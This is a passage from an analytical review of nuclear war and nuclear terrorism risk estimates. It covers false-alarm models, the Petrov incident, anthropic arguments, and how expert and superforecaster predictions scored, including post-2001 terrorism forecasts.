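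The authors assume that these filters weaken in a crisis. Their *Appendix and Supplement* explains that, at times of high tension, one set of sensors would be enough for a high-confidence warning, and officers might treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. An ordinary alarm could then reach the president if officers failed to explain it in time. They would have up to half an hour for a land-based missile, but practically no time for one fired from a submarine near the coast.

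The authors used Hellman's rate of one crisis in 50 years as the most likely value and allowed anything from zero to three, so their calculation is not independent of his. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range. In the June 2013 version of the article, the median risk is 0.9% a year and the mean is 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. On the assumption that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the interval runs from 0.001% to 5%.

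Much of this uncertainty comes from how long leaders would have to decide, how many second-level alarms occur, and whether leaders would fire. There is almost no evidence on the last of these. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion on which a leader explicitly considered a nuclear response to a false warning. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a missile, and President Yeltsin did not fire. Barrett and colleagues use a uniform prior, which gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2) for the probability of a failure that has never happened in n opportunities. With one opportunity, the estimate is one in three. They acknowledge that the method is better at producing ranges than best guesses, and that some of their inputs are probably too high. However, the model leaves out many ways the system could fail.

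Oddly, the method also implies that halving the number of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half. Fewer alarms mean fewer recorded cases of officers dismissing one, and so less evidence that officers can be trusted to do so.

The model is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the total risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. The comparison can still be useful even if both figures are far too high.

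### Lundgren's three routes to war

*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) estimates the chance of nuclear war if the world could repeat the 66 years from 1945, after allowing for the fact that no nuclear war happened the first time.

The first route is a crisis that leads directly to war. Lundgren averaged Kennedy's odds with Bundy's and got a 21.3% chance of war from the Cuban crisis. He assumed that all the other Cold War crises combined were as dangerous as the Cuban one. Since none of these crises led to war, he lowered the estimate to 7.5% for Cuba and 7.5% for the others combined, or 14.3% in all.

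The second route is a mishap that one side mistakes for an attack. Lundgren started from a list of twenty American mishaps compiled by the radiologist Alan Phillips, assumed about as many on the Soviet side, and added two Soviet incidents that came to light later. He weighted them by danger, so that a false missile warning counted five times as much as an ordinary mishap in a crisis, and arrived at 100 units of risk. Before looking at the outcomes, he gave each unit a 10% chance of being mistaken for an attack, a weak assumption worth only five observations. He found one mistake in the 100 units, so the estimate became

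(0.5 + 1) / (5 + 100) = 1.4% per unit

Most such mistakes would not have led to war. After allowing for that, Lundgren estimated the risk of nuclear war from mishaps during the Cold War at 34.9%.

The single mistake was the alarm of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow when Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he had no hard evidence. The system was new, an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, and he had "a funny feeling". Lundgren counts this as a failure of the Soviet command, which had built an error-prone system and escaped the consequences because one officer departed from procedure. The incident has by far the largest effect on his model. Without it, the estimate per unit falls to 0.5% and the risk from mishaps to 14.6%.

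The third route is a conventional world war that turns nuclear. Two general wars began between 1855 and 1945, a period with 80 peaceful years, so Lundgren started from a rate of 2.5% a year and allowed for nuclear deterrence lowering that rate by an unknown amount. He guessed that 65% of such wars would turn nuclear. This route adds a 19.2% risk.

Together, the three routes give a 60.9% probability of nuclear war. Lundgren assigns all of this risk to the 44 years of the Cold War, which works out to 2.1% a year. Spread over the full 66 years, it is 1.4% a year. When he halved or doubled all ten of his main assumptions at once, the total probability ranged from 16.4% to 94.7%.

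His 60.9% estimate of the probability of nuclear war includes the chance of two events that never happened, a conventional world war and a severe crisis after 1976, when he assumes both sides were under pressure to fire on warning. If he counts only the crises and mishaps that occurred, the estimate falls to 44.3%, so his conclusion that war was more likely than not depends on those two events. Including them is reasonable, because the number of crises was also partly luck, but the evidence for them is weaker.

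### What the peace since 1945 can test

The table converts each estimate to an annual rate and shows the chance that 81 years would pass without the kind of war the estimate covers. It spreads Lundgren's figures over 66 years.

| Calculation | Type of war | Annual rate | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 98% to 67% |
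| Hellman, 2022 | Major nuclear war from any cause, before the invasion of Ukraine | 1% (0.33% to 3%) | 44% (76% to 8%) |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) | 48% (98% to 0.3%) |
| Lundgren, 2013 | War from crises, mishaps or conventional war | 1.4% (0.27% to 4.4%) | 32% (80% to 3%) |

The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence only against the highest rates. The three central estimates, at 32% to 48%, are too close together to be ranked by this evidence. Barrett and colleagues tried a similar check using the 37 years from 1975, when roughly the present warning systems came into use. It ruled out only rates above 8%, and they conceded that the test was of little use to the many readers who would already consider 8% too high. The absence of nuclear war is not an independent test of Lundgren's figure, because he had already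 lowered his estimates to account for it.

### Near misses as danger and as reassurance

Analysts of the same incidents reach different estimates partly because they disagree about what the incidents are evidence of. The Cuban crisis is the clearest example. Hellman gives a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis would lead to nuclear use. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves 2019) uses a range of 30% to 60% for nuclear war. Lundgren estimates about 14% after including the mishaps that might have happened during the crisis. Lundgren lowers his estimate because the crisis ended peacefully, while Hellman relies on what historians have since learned about the submarines and the battlefield weapons.

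Even counting the incidents involves choices. Graves counts only two, in 1962 and 1983. He measures from the first, which gives one new incident in the 57 years to 2019. Starting in 1945 would have given two in 74 years, or one every 37 years. He reports an 11% chance of nuclear war over the next 40 years, but multiplying his two central inputs and compounding the result over that period gives about 27%.

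Lundgren's 2013 model counts the Petrov incident as the one time in a hundred that the system failed. The model by Barrett and colleagues, also from 2013, treats it as roughly a second-level alarm that never reached the third level, which means the filter worked. Both descriptions fit the facts. Designers include officers in a warning system for their judgement, so Petrov's decision can count as the system working. But if the outcome depended on who was on duty that night, it is weak evidence of what would happen the next time.

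Simply adding incidents to the list cannot settle this. Suppose there were n false alarms in 81 years, none of them led to war, and an analyst uses a uniform prior for the chance that one would. The estimated risk per year is

(n / 81) × 1 / (n + 2)

The estimated risk of nuclear war is 0.4% a year with one alarm, 1.0% with ten, and 1.2% with a hundred. Each newly discovered alarm raises the estimated frequency of alarms but lowers the estimated danger of each one, because the new alarm also ended safely. The estimate therefore never exceeds 1 in 81 a year, no matter how many alarms are added. This limit is almost exactly what a uniform prior gives after 81 years without nuclear war, using no information about alarms.

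The political scientist Andrew Bennett, who wrote another chapter of the Johns Hopkins study, points out that the public list of close calls is biased and incomplete because governments keep many records secret. He suggests that a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk of nuclear war. It would set a lower bound on the number of close calls, but whether it would also raise the estimated chance of war depends on how the newly revealed incidents ended.

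What a false alarm implies about the risk of nuclear war therefore depends on how it was stopped. It is reassuring if several independent checks would each have stopped it, but worrying if a single officer stopped it on a hunch, unless there is evidence that most officers would have done the same. A commenter in the online discussion of *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* suggests that closer study might show that behaviour like Petrov's is common under extreme pressure, and that there are more safeguards than the public histories reveal. This is possible, but the commenter offers it as a hypothesis, without evidence from the archives.

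War games could supply some of the missing evidence. Hellman proposes using games that ended badly, such as one in 1983 that escalated out of control and one in 2018 that ended in global nuclear war. The Kennedy-era game about Berlin, however, suggested a lower risk. A fair estimate would have to include every game, but many results are secret.

### Observer selection

Some writers think that the peaceful record is misleading because, if things had gone badly enough, nobody would be here to examine it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made this argument mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. For people who are alive afterward, the chance that the catastrophe lies in their past is

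PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening (P) and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it (Q), it would appear in only about 9% of the histories that still contain people. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own history would put it too low by a factor of 5.5. This error grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from history about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

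The error almost disappears when people are likely to survive. With P still at 50% but Q at 90%, the factor is 1.06. People would probably survive most nuclear wars, and *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) argues that such a war would threaten a global catastrophe but not human extinction. People would still have been alive to read about a nuclear war in 1962 or 1983. One could object that there would be fewer of them and set Q to the share of humanity left alive. In a nuclear winter that kills 80% of the world's population, a case Lundgren considers, Q would then be 20% and the factor would be 3.

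Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, raises a more basic objection, which applies even to catastrophes that would kill everyone. Thomas accepts that survivors will tend to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But their long survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel.

Thomas gives the example of a man who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Each time it lands heads, there is a fixed chance that his dog will bark, but the dog never does. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the bias, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. Heads stand for eruptions, and a bark stands for an eruption that ends all life. Such an eruption would also kill the observer, but Thomas argues that this makes no difference,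 because a Martian watching the Earth in safety should draw the same conclusion from the same record.

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies a similar objection to the Cold War. Suppose 100 inhabited planets each go through a cold war, and as many people live on each planet before the war as after it, if the planet survives. If cold wars are very dangerous, 99 planets are destroyed, and one person in 101 lives after a cold war. If they are fairly safe, ten planets are destroyed, and 90 people in 190 live after one. Someone who finds that the cold war is already over should therefore favour the safer possibility by almost fifty to one.

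An exception came up in the discussion under the post. If people compare themselves only with others who live after the invention of nuclear weapons, and everyone in that group also lives after the cold war, then living after the cold war is no evidence either way. The post's author considers this an odd choice of group, because someone who made it would learn nothing from surviving the last cold war but would treat surviving the next one as a sign of safety.

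## Expert forecasts of nuclear war and proliferation since 1988

A simpler way to estimate the risk of nuclear war is to ask specialists for a probability, record it and wait to see what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert forecasts in the 1980s because of an argument about nuclear weapons. Doves were convinced that President Reagan's arms buildup would cause a nuclear war, and hawks were convinced that only the buildup would prevent one. Scoblic (2023), in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, notes that nobody could test either claim, and that this did little to reduce either side's confidence.

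Tetlock collected forecasts on many political questions whose answers would later be known. In the early results, events that experts called certain happened only 80% of the time, and experts were generally no more accurate than well-informed amateurs. Most of the forecasts covered five years or less, but a few from 1988 and 1997 extended to 25 years, and Tetlock and colleagues scored these after the last deadline passed in 2022.

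### Which countries would get the bomb

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and eleven of the second counted as proliferation specialists because they had worked or published on the subject. The rest were highly educated generalists. Each time, the forecasters considered twenty countries, plus any terrorist or other non-state group. They estimated the chance that each would openly declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Most took about an hour to give all 63 estimates.

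Answers had to be multiples of 10%. When some forecasters complained, the researchers told them to round down anything closer to zero than to 10%, so a forecaster who thought the chance was 4% had to write zero. Of all the answers, including those on borders, 65% were zeros. This hardly affects the Brier scores, but it makes the log scores depend on the number that replaces zero.

Three countries on the lists declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea after its first test in 2006. On average, the specialists had given a 72% chance to the countries that did so within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists had given the same two groups 52% and 13%. In 1997, nine years before North Korea's first test, one specialist wrote that South Asia and North Korea were the main worries and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away".

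The 1997 forecasters also estimated the probabilities of 40 changes to national borders through secession, force or negotiation. The table shows the average Brier scores at 25 years, where lower is better.

| Forecaster or rule | Proliferation | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Others | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always predict the actual base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
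| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The base-rate rule is a demanding benchmark because it uses hindsight. Nobody in 1988 could have known that 12% of the proliferation questions would turn out positive. Both groups beat it, and the specialists beat it easily on proliferation.

Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists' lead over the generalists was highly significant, but the test treats 126 combinations of country, year and deadline as separate cases. Only three countries changed status, and Pakistan tested within weeks of India and in response to it. A forecaster who was right about Pakistan at ten years was also right at 25. The results are therefore weaker evidence of skill than the significance level implies, but they are still some evidence. The lead remained when the researchers looked only at the three countries that went nuclear, and again when they added Iran,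 so it didn't come only from writing off easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil.

Forecasters overestimated proliferation over 25 years but not over ten. Their 25-year probabilities were on average about six percentage points higher than the actual rate of 12%, with specialists four points too high and the others six. Kennedy had also overestimated proliferation in 1960, by far more.

Specialists were no better than generalists at forecasting border changes. Nine of the 40 changes happened, and the specialists had given them an average of 37% at 25 years, slightly less than the generalists' 41%. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues consider is that the science of building a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes. They also suspect that one could reproduce most of the specialists' proliferation forecasts by answering a few questions: whether a country has an active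 weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether reassurance or pressure could make it stop.

No such checklist exists for nuclear war. A weapons programme takes years and leaves evidence, while a war can grow out of a crisis that nobody foresaw. War therefore looks more like the border questions than the proliferation questions, so a good record on proliferation is only a weak reason to trust the same forecasters about war.

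### The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat against a military or civilian target, excluding warning shots. The table gives the average answers and the equivalent annual rates.

| Period | Specialists | Annual rate | Others | Annual rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, to 2007 | 5% | 0.51% | 13% | 1.4% | No use |
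| 25 years, to 2022 | 11% | 0.47% | 18% | 0.79% | No use |
| 50 years, to 2047 | 29% | 0.68% | 30% | 0.71% | Open |
| 100 years, to 2097 | 40% | 0.51% | 42% | 0.54% | Open |

The specialists' figures are close to what a constant risk of 0.5% a year would produce. Compounding their 5% for the first decade gives 12% over 25 years, 23% over 50 and 40% over 100. Compounding the others' first-decade figure gives 29%, 50% and 75%, far above their actual forecasts. They may have expected the danger to fade, or they may have adjusted too little from their first answer, a common mistake with cumulative risk. Part of the gap also comes from compounding an average of forecasts that differed widely.

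The specialists' average for the first decade was 5%, but none of them can have given that answer, because the scale didn't include it. The standard deviation was also five points, so about half of the eleven must have answered zero and the rest 10%. Those who answered zero may have meant anything from one in a million to 4%. The average, equivalent to half a percent a year, is therefore partly a product of the scale.

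Both groups were right to put war below 50%, and the specialists scored better because they gave lower probabilities. Their average Brier score was practically zero at ten years and 0.02 at 25, against 0.04 and 0.07 for the others. But the average specialist forecast gave an 89% chance to 25 years without nuclear use and the others' average was 82%, so the outcome was only 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' forecast.

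Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts for two hypothetical histories to see how much the ranking depended on a single outcome. A war before 2007 would have made both the 10-year and 25-year forecasts wrong, while a later war would have made only the 25-year forecasts wrong. The scores below are averages over the two deadlines.

| History | Brier, specialists | Brier, others | Log, specialists | Log, others |
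|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The specialists score worse in both hypothetical histories because the group that gives the lower probability necessarily does. Their lead on proliferation holds up better under changed assumptions. It grew slightly when the researchers assumed that Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, and the specialists still led in a hypothetical arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya.

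Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was robust, and who counted few close calls during the Cold War, gave lower probabilities of war and so scored better. These forecasts therefore also depend on disputed judgments about near misses, and the scores can't show which judgments are right.

One aim of the exercise was to use accuracy at 10 and 25 years to judge whose longer forecasts to trust. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so their earlier accuracy didn't help in choosing between them.

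### Forecasts after the invasion of Ukraine

Within two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the forecasting platform Metaculus had asked 13 of its most accurate and experienced users about nuclear escalation. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives their median forecasts as of 24 March.

| Event before 2023 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale exchange between the US and Russia, with at least 100 warheads from each | 0.35% | No |
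| Russian detonation that kills someone outside Russia | 2% | No |
| Nuclear detonation in Ukraine | 1% or less | No |
| Any Russian detonation, including a test | 11% | No |
| Russian nuclear weapons placed in Belarus | 35% | No, but they arrived in 2023 |

The document's own summary gives lower figures for the last two rows, about 7% for a Russian test and 30% for Belarus. For most questions the panel could not enter anything below 1%. The 1997 scale had a more severe version of this problem.

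The panel thought a false alarm was more likely than deliberate escalation to cause a full-scale war. It started from two incidents in 50 years (the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995), or 4% a year, so it relied on much the same history as the formal models. A 0.35% chance over the remaining nine months of 2022 is equivalent to about 0.45% a year. Metaculus described this as similar to the annual risk during the Cold War, which is surprising because Russia had just raised the readiness of its nuclear forces.

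None of the listed events happened in 2022. The Belarus forecast scored worst, with a Brier score of 0.12, although Russia did move the weapons there the following year. Scoblic reports that the wider Metaculus community's estimate stayed below 0.5% on the narrower question of whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine during 2023, and Russia did not use one that year.

A median can hide enormous disagreement among forecasters. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated a Londoner's chance of dying in a Russian nuclear explosion within a month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest.

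Different starting probabilities may explain some of this kind of disagreement. In an online exchange about another group's forecast of nuclear war, Peter and Josh questioned listing the possible outcomes and treating them as equally likely before looking at the evidence. If the only outcomes are "contained" and "not contained", the starting probability of large-scale war is one in two. It falls to one in six if the list separates containment on one battlefield, in one region, in Ukraine and in the neighbouring countries, and adds a one-off accident. They also asked whether anyone had validated such methods on rare events.

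According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence analysts judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops at Kherson. The Russians withdrew in November without being encircled, so the forecast can't be scored. It was also compatible with a low overall risk, provided that an encirclement was unlikely.

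The American government acted on the estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Carnegie links it to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later explained American caution about long-range weapons for Ukraine by saying that even a rise in the risk "from 5 to 15 per cent" was extremely serious.

### The 2024 survey

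*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with Open Nuclear Network, a group that works on reducing nuclear risk, surveyed 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters in the spring and summer of 2024. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within any five-year period by 2045.

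The median estimate was 5% among specialists, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a separate sample of 401 members of the public. The middle half of estimates ran from 1% to 18.5% for specialists and from 0.15% to 2.3% for superforecasters. Those who gave high figures cited the wars and tensions among nuclear powers, new weapons and the decay of arms control. Those who gave low figures cited the long record of non-use, and some thought 10 million deaths would require attacks on several major cities.

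Participants put in much more effort than those in 1997, spending a median of nine hours on two questionnaires, and they could enter any probability. The sample has its own weaknesses. The researchers wrote directly to 514 specialists, and those who finished may have been unusually interested in the risk. A quarter of the specialists were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia, and most worked in universities and think tanks rather than in governments.

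The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. The median specialist gave a 1% chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, before 2030, and a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent one, launched in response to a false alarm. Together that is about 0.4% a year, or 8% by 2045 at that rate. The median specialist also said that a deliberate detonation would multiply the risk of catastrophe by four, from 5% to 20%. But an 8% chance of nuclear use and a 20% chance of catastrophe afterward give less than 2%, not 5%. Medians of separate questions don't have to multiply consistently, and some specialists may expect more danger after 2030, but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on the 5%. Williams and colleagues discarded at least one incoherent answer from 50 of the 151 participants.

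Nobody can check the main forecast for two decades, so the researchers tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the specialists' median answer. The method has some support from other geopolitical questions, but its results here conflicted. Specialists who were worst at predicting their colleagues' view of the catastrophe risk gave the highest forecasts of it, with a median of 25%. Yet those who best predicted their colleagues' answers about events before 2030 also tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe. The method also doesn't test whether the specialists' views are correct.

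Workshops held by the Carnegie Endowment in the same year found much wider disagreement. Thirty-six specialists and forecasters considered hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of every step from there to a nuclear strike on a U.S. state. For one crisis with China, estimates for that final outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Carnegie acknowledges that differences among the smallest estimates are probably meaningless, but the spread remained very large without the extremes.

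The workshop participants were oddly confident about how a war would start. Assuming a crisis ended in a strike on an American state, they gave their favourite of sixteen escalation paths a 70% to 75% chance on average. But they chose at least five different favourites for each crisis, so most of them must have been wrong about the most likely path.

### Has the estimated risk changed?

Comparing the 1997 and 2024 forecasts requires some care because the main question in 1997 concerned any use of a nuclear weapon in combat, while the one in 2024 concerned at least 10 million deaths. Williams and colleagues also list the 1997 50-year forecasts of 29% and 30% as medians, but they are means, which a few high answers can pull well above the median. The mean of the 2024 specialists' forecasts must have been at least 6%, since a quarter of them answered 18.5% or more.

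The 2024 questions about deliberate and inadvertent detonations are more similar to the 1997 question. The table shows the sum of their two medians and counts from April 2024.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 1997 | Use in combat within 25 years | 11% | 0.47% |
| Generalists, 1997 | Use in combat within 25 years | 18% | 0.79% |
| Metaculus panel, 2022 | Full-scale US–Russian exchange that year | 0.35% | 0.45% |
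| Specialists, 2024 | Deliberate or inadvertent detonation before 2030 | About 2.3% | 0.41% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Deliberate or inadvertent detonation before 2030 | About 0.6% | 0.11% |
| Specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Public, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 10% | 0.51% |

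On this comparison, the specialists' estimate changed little in 27 years, from 0.47% a year to 0.41%, despite the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests and the invasion of Ukraine. The similarity is partly luck, because the two estimates came from different people using different scales. Still, there is no sign that a quarter of a century of peace made specialists much calmer, or that the war in Ukraine made them much more alarmed. Public opinion changed more, with polls cited by Williams and colleagues showing that the share of American adults who thought nuclear war likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% two years later, although the two figures come from different pollsters.

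The specialists were less worried than the generalists in 1997 and more worried than the superforecasters in 2024. These results are compatible, because the public and the generalists gave the highest estimates, the specialists came next, and the superforecasters, who were selected for accuracy, gave the lowest. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports a similar gap in the 2022 tournament, where the median estimate of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8% among specialists and 4% among superforecasters. At the Carnegie workshops, however, estimates did not differ by type of expertise.

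Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that closed within about six months, so their records alone are not enough reason to side with them. The 25-year evidence favours specialists, but only on proliferation.

A later article based on the 2024 survey, summarized in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, reports the same medians of 5% and 1%. Five smaller questions in the survey, including ones about the number of warheads in the world and deaths in Ukraine during 2025, had answers due in 2026. Those answers can show which forecasters follow nuclear affairs closely, but they provide little evidence about whose estimates of catastrophe are right.

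The questions that run to 2030 are more useful because they concern more likely events. The median specialist gave a 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons, and the median superforecaster gave 30%. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the medians were 25% and 19%. The groups differed most on fighting between India and Pakistan that kills more than 500 people in a year, at 20% and 6.5%. If that happens, the result will favour the specialists by three to one, and if it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 1.2 to one. On the main question, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.04 to one if no nuclear catastrophe occurs by 2045.

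## Forecasts of nuclear and biological terrorism after 2001

Most estimates of nuclear risk concern wars between states. After al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, and letters containing anthrax killed five more that autumn, many American officials and scholars came to think that terrorists were more likely than states to use a nuclear or biological weapon. Several of them published forecasts whose deadlines have now passed without a nuclear attack.

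### The forecasts and their scores

The best-known forecast came from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, Allison (2004) warned that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead" unless Washington changed course "and fast". He made the same forecast in his book *Nuclear Terrorism*, published the same year, on the condition that governments "keep doing what they are doing today".

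In an article with the same title as the book, Allison (2018) recalled the forecast as covering an attack anywhere in the world, which is a weaker claim than the original. He had also bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that terrorists would carry out a nuclear attack before 31 December 2014. After losing, he put the chance of an attack somewhere by the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher". Martin Rees also made a bet, with the psychologist Steven Pinker, over a biological disaster.

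Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, polled a larger group. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports that 85 of the 132 experts he sent questionnaires to replied, including Allison. On average they gave a 29.2% chance to "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years, and the median was 20%. The question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists, though 79% thought terrorists more likely. Lugar also asked about biological and chemical terrorism with "numerous fatalities", and about an attack affecting a major part of a city with a dirty bomb, which uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material.

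Bunn (2006), also at Harvard, calculated in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* a 29% chance that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within ten years. He offered this as a worked example with plausible inputs and called its match with Lugar's average a coincidence. The highest figure came from Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. He told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was "maybe 20 percent per year", as quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007). The blogger would have put the chance ten times lower.

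In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had set up and which included Allison, made a broader forecast. Its report *The Clock Is Ticking* repeats the warning that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commissioners also thought the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear, as the commission (2010) recalled in a later report.

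Each forecast in the table is scored as if the event did not happen. "More likely than not" is treated as 51%, the odds at which Allison bet, and Garwin's rate is assumed to have held for ten years.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorism in the United States | 2014 | 51% | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Lugar survey average, 2005 | Nuclear attack by anyone, anywhere | 2015 | 29.2% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
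| Lugar survey average, 2005 | Major biological terrorism | 2015 | 32.6% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Lugar survey average, 2005 | Major chemical terrorism | 2015 | 30.5% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Lugar survey average, 2005 | Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 2015 | 39.8% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Bunn, 2006 | Nuclear terrorism anywhere | 2016 | 29% | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear explosion in an American or European city | 2017 | 89% | 0.80 | 2.23 |
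| Commission, 2008 | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | 2013 | 51% | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Allison, 2018 | Nuclear terrorism anywhere | 2024 | 51% | 0.26 | 0.71 |

Averaging makes the Lugar respondents look slightly more accurate than they were. Four of the 79 who answered the ten-year nuclear question put the chance at 100%, so their individual log scores are infinite. The respondents also expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did. The median respondent predicted four new nuclear powers in ten years, but only North Korea tested a first bomb in that time.

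The 29.2% average equals 3.4% a year, about seven times the rate implied by the 1997 specialists' 25-year forecast of nuclear use. The September 11 attacks gave people a reason to raise their estimates, but Lugar's method may have added to the increase. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) points out that Lugar and his staff picked experts they knew, and that he wanted to draw attention to the spread of such weapons. Lugar had warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most people who cited it ignored the warning.

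Some citations also changed what the numbers meant. In a companion review of the citations, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote a paper that applied the 29.2% to attacks on the United States alone. They also list a news story with a headline about a 70% chance of a "nuclear terrorist act", but Lugar's 70% was a rough upper figure for any of the four kinds of attack, including a dirty bomb.

A Wall Street Journal columnist quoted in the same review suspected that arms experts overstate risk because a bigger threat makes their expertise more valuable. That may be true of some, but in 1997 the proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities of nuclear use than the generalists did.

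### A quiet decade against 29% and against 20% a year

A forecast that gives a 29% chance of an attack within a decade implies a 71% chance of no attack, so a decade without one is hardly surprising. That outcome was 1.4 times as likely under a sceptic's forecast of 1%, so someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now give the sceptic's about 58% of the weight.

At Garwin's rate of 20% a year, the chance of ten years without an attack is 0.8^10, or 11%, so such a decade favours the sceptic over Garwin by about nine to one. Reaching the same odds against Bunn's rate would take nearly 70 years without an attack. However, Garwin may not have meant the rate to last, and over a single year without an attack his 20% has a respectable Brier score of 0.04.

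Allison uses this kind of reasoning to defend the 2004 forecast. A coin weighted 51% toward heads will often land tails, even twice running, and he thinks it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to prove him wrong. This is roughly right, since rejecting the forecast by the usual 5% standard would take a little over four decades without an attack. But a shorter period without one can still be evidence against the forecast. Two decades without an attack had a 24% chance under Allison's forecasts and a 98% chance under a sceptic's 1% per decade, which favours the sceptic by about four to one.

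The four misses in Lugar's survey are weaker evidence against the respondents' estimates than four independent misses would be. The average estimates for the four events add up to 1.3 expected events within ten years. If the events were independent, these estimates implied a 20% chance that none would occur. The chance was probably higher, because one capable terrorist group would have raised the risk of all four.

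### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The 2008 commission's forecast is much harder to check than a forecast of a terrorist nuclear explosion, because the answer depends on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. American federal law includes ordinary bombs. Prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction after he and his brother set off pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Under that definition the forecast was correct but trivial, since terrorists set off bombs every year.

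In April 2013, somebody mailed letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator. The treaty against biological weapons covers such toxins, so this was arguably a biological attack, although it killed nobody. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, which the United States and its allies blamed on the Syrian army rather than terrorists.

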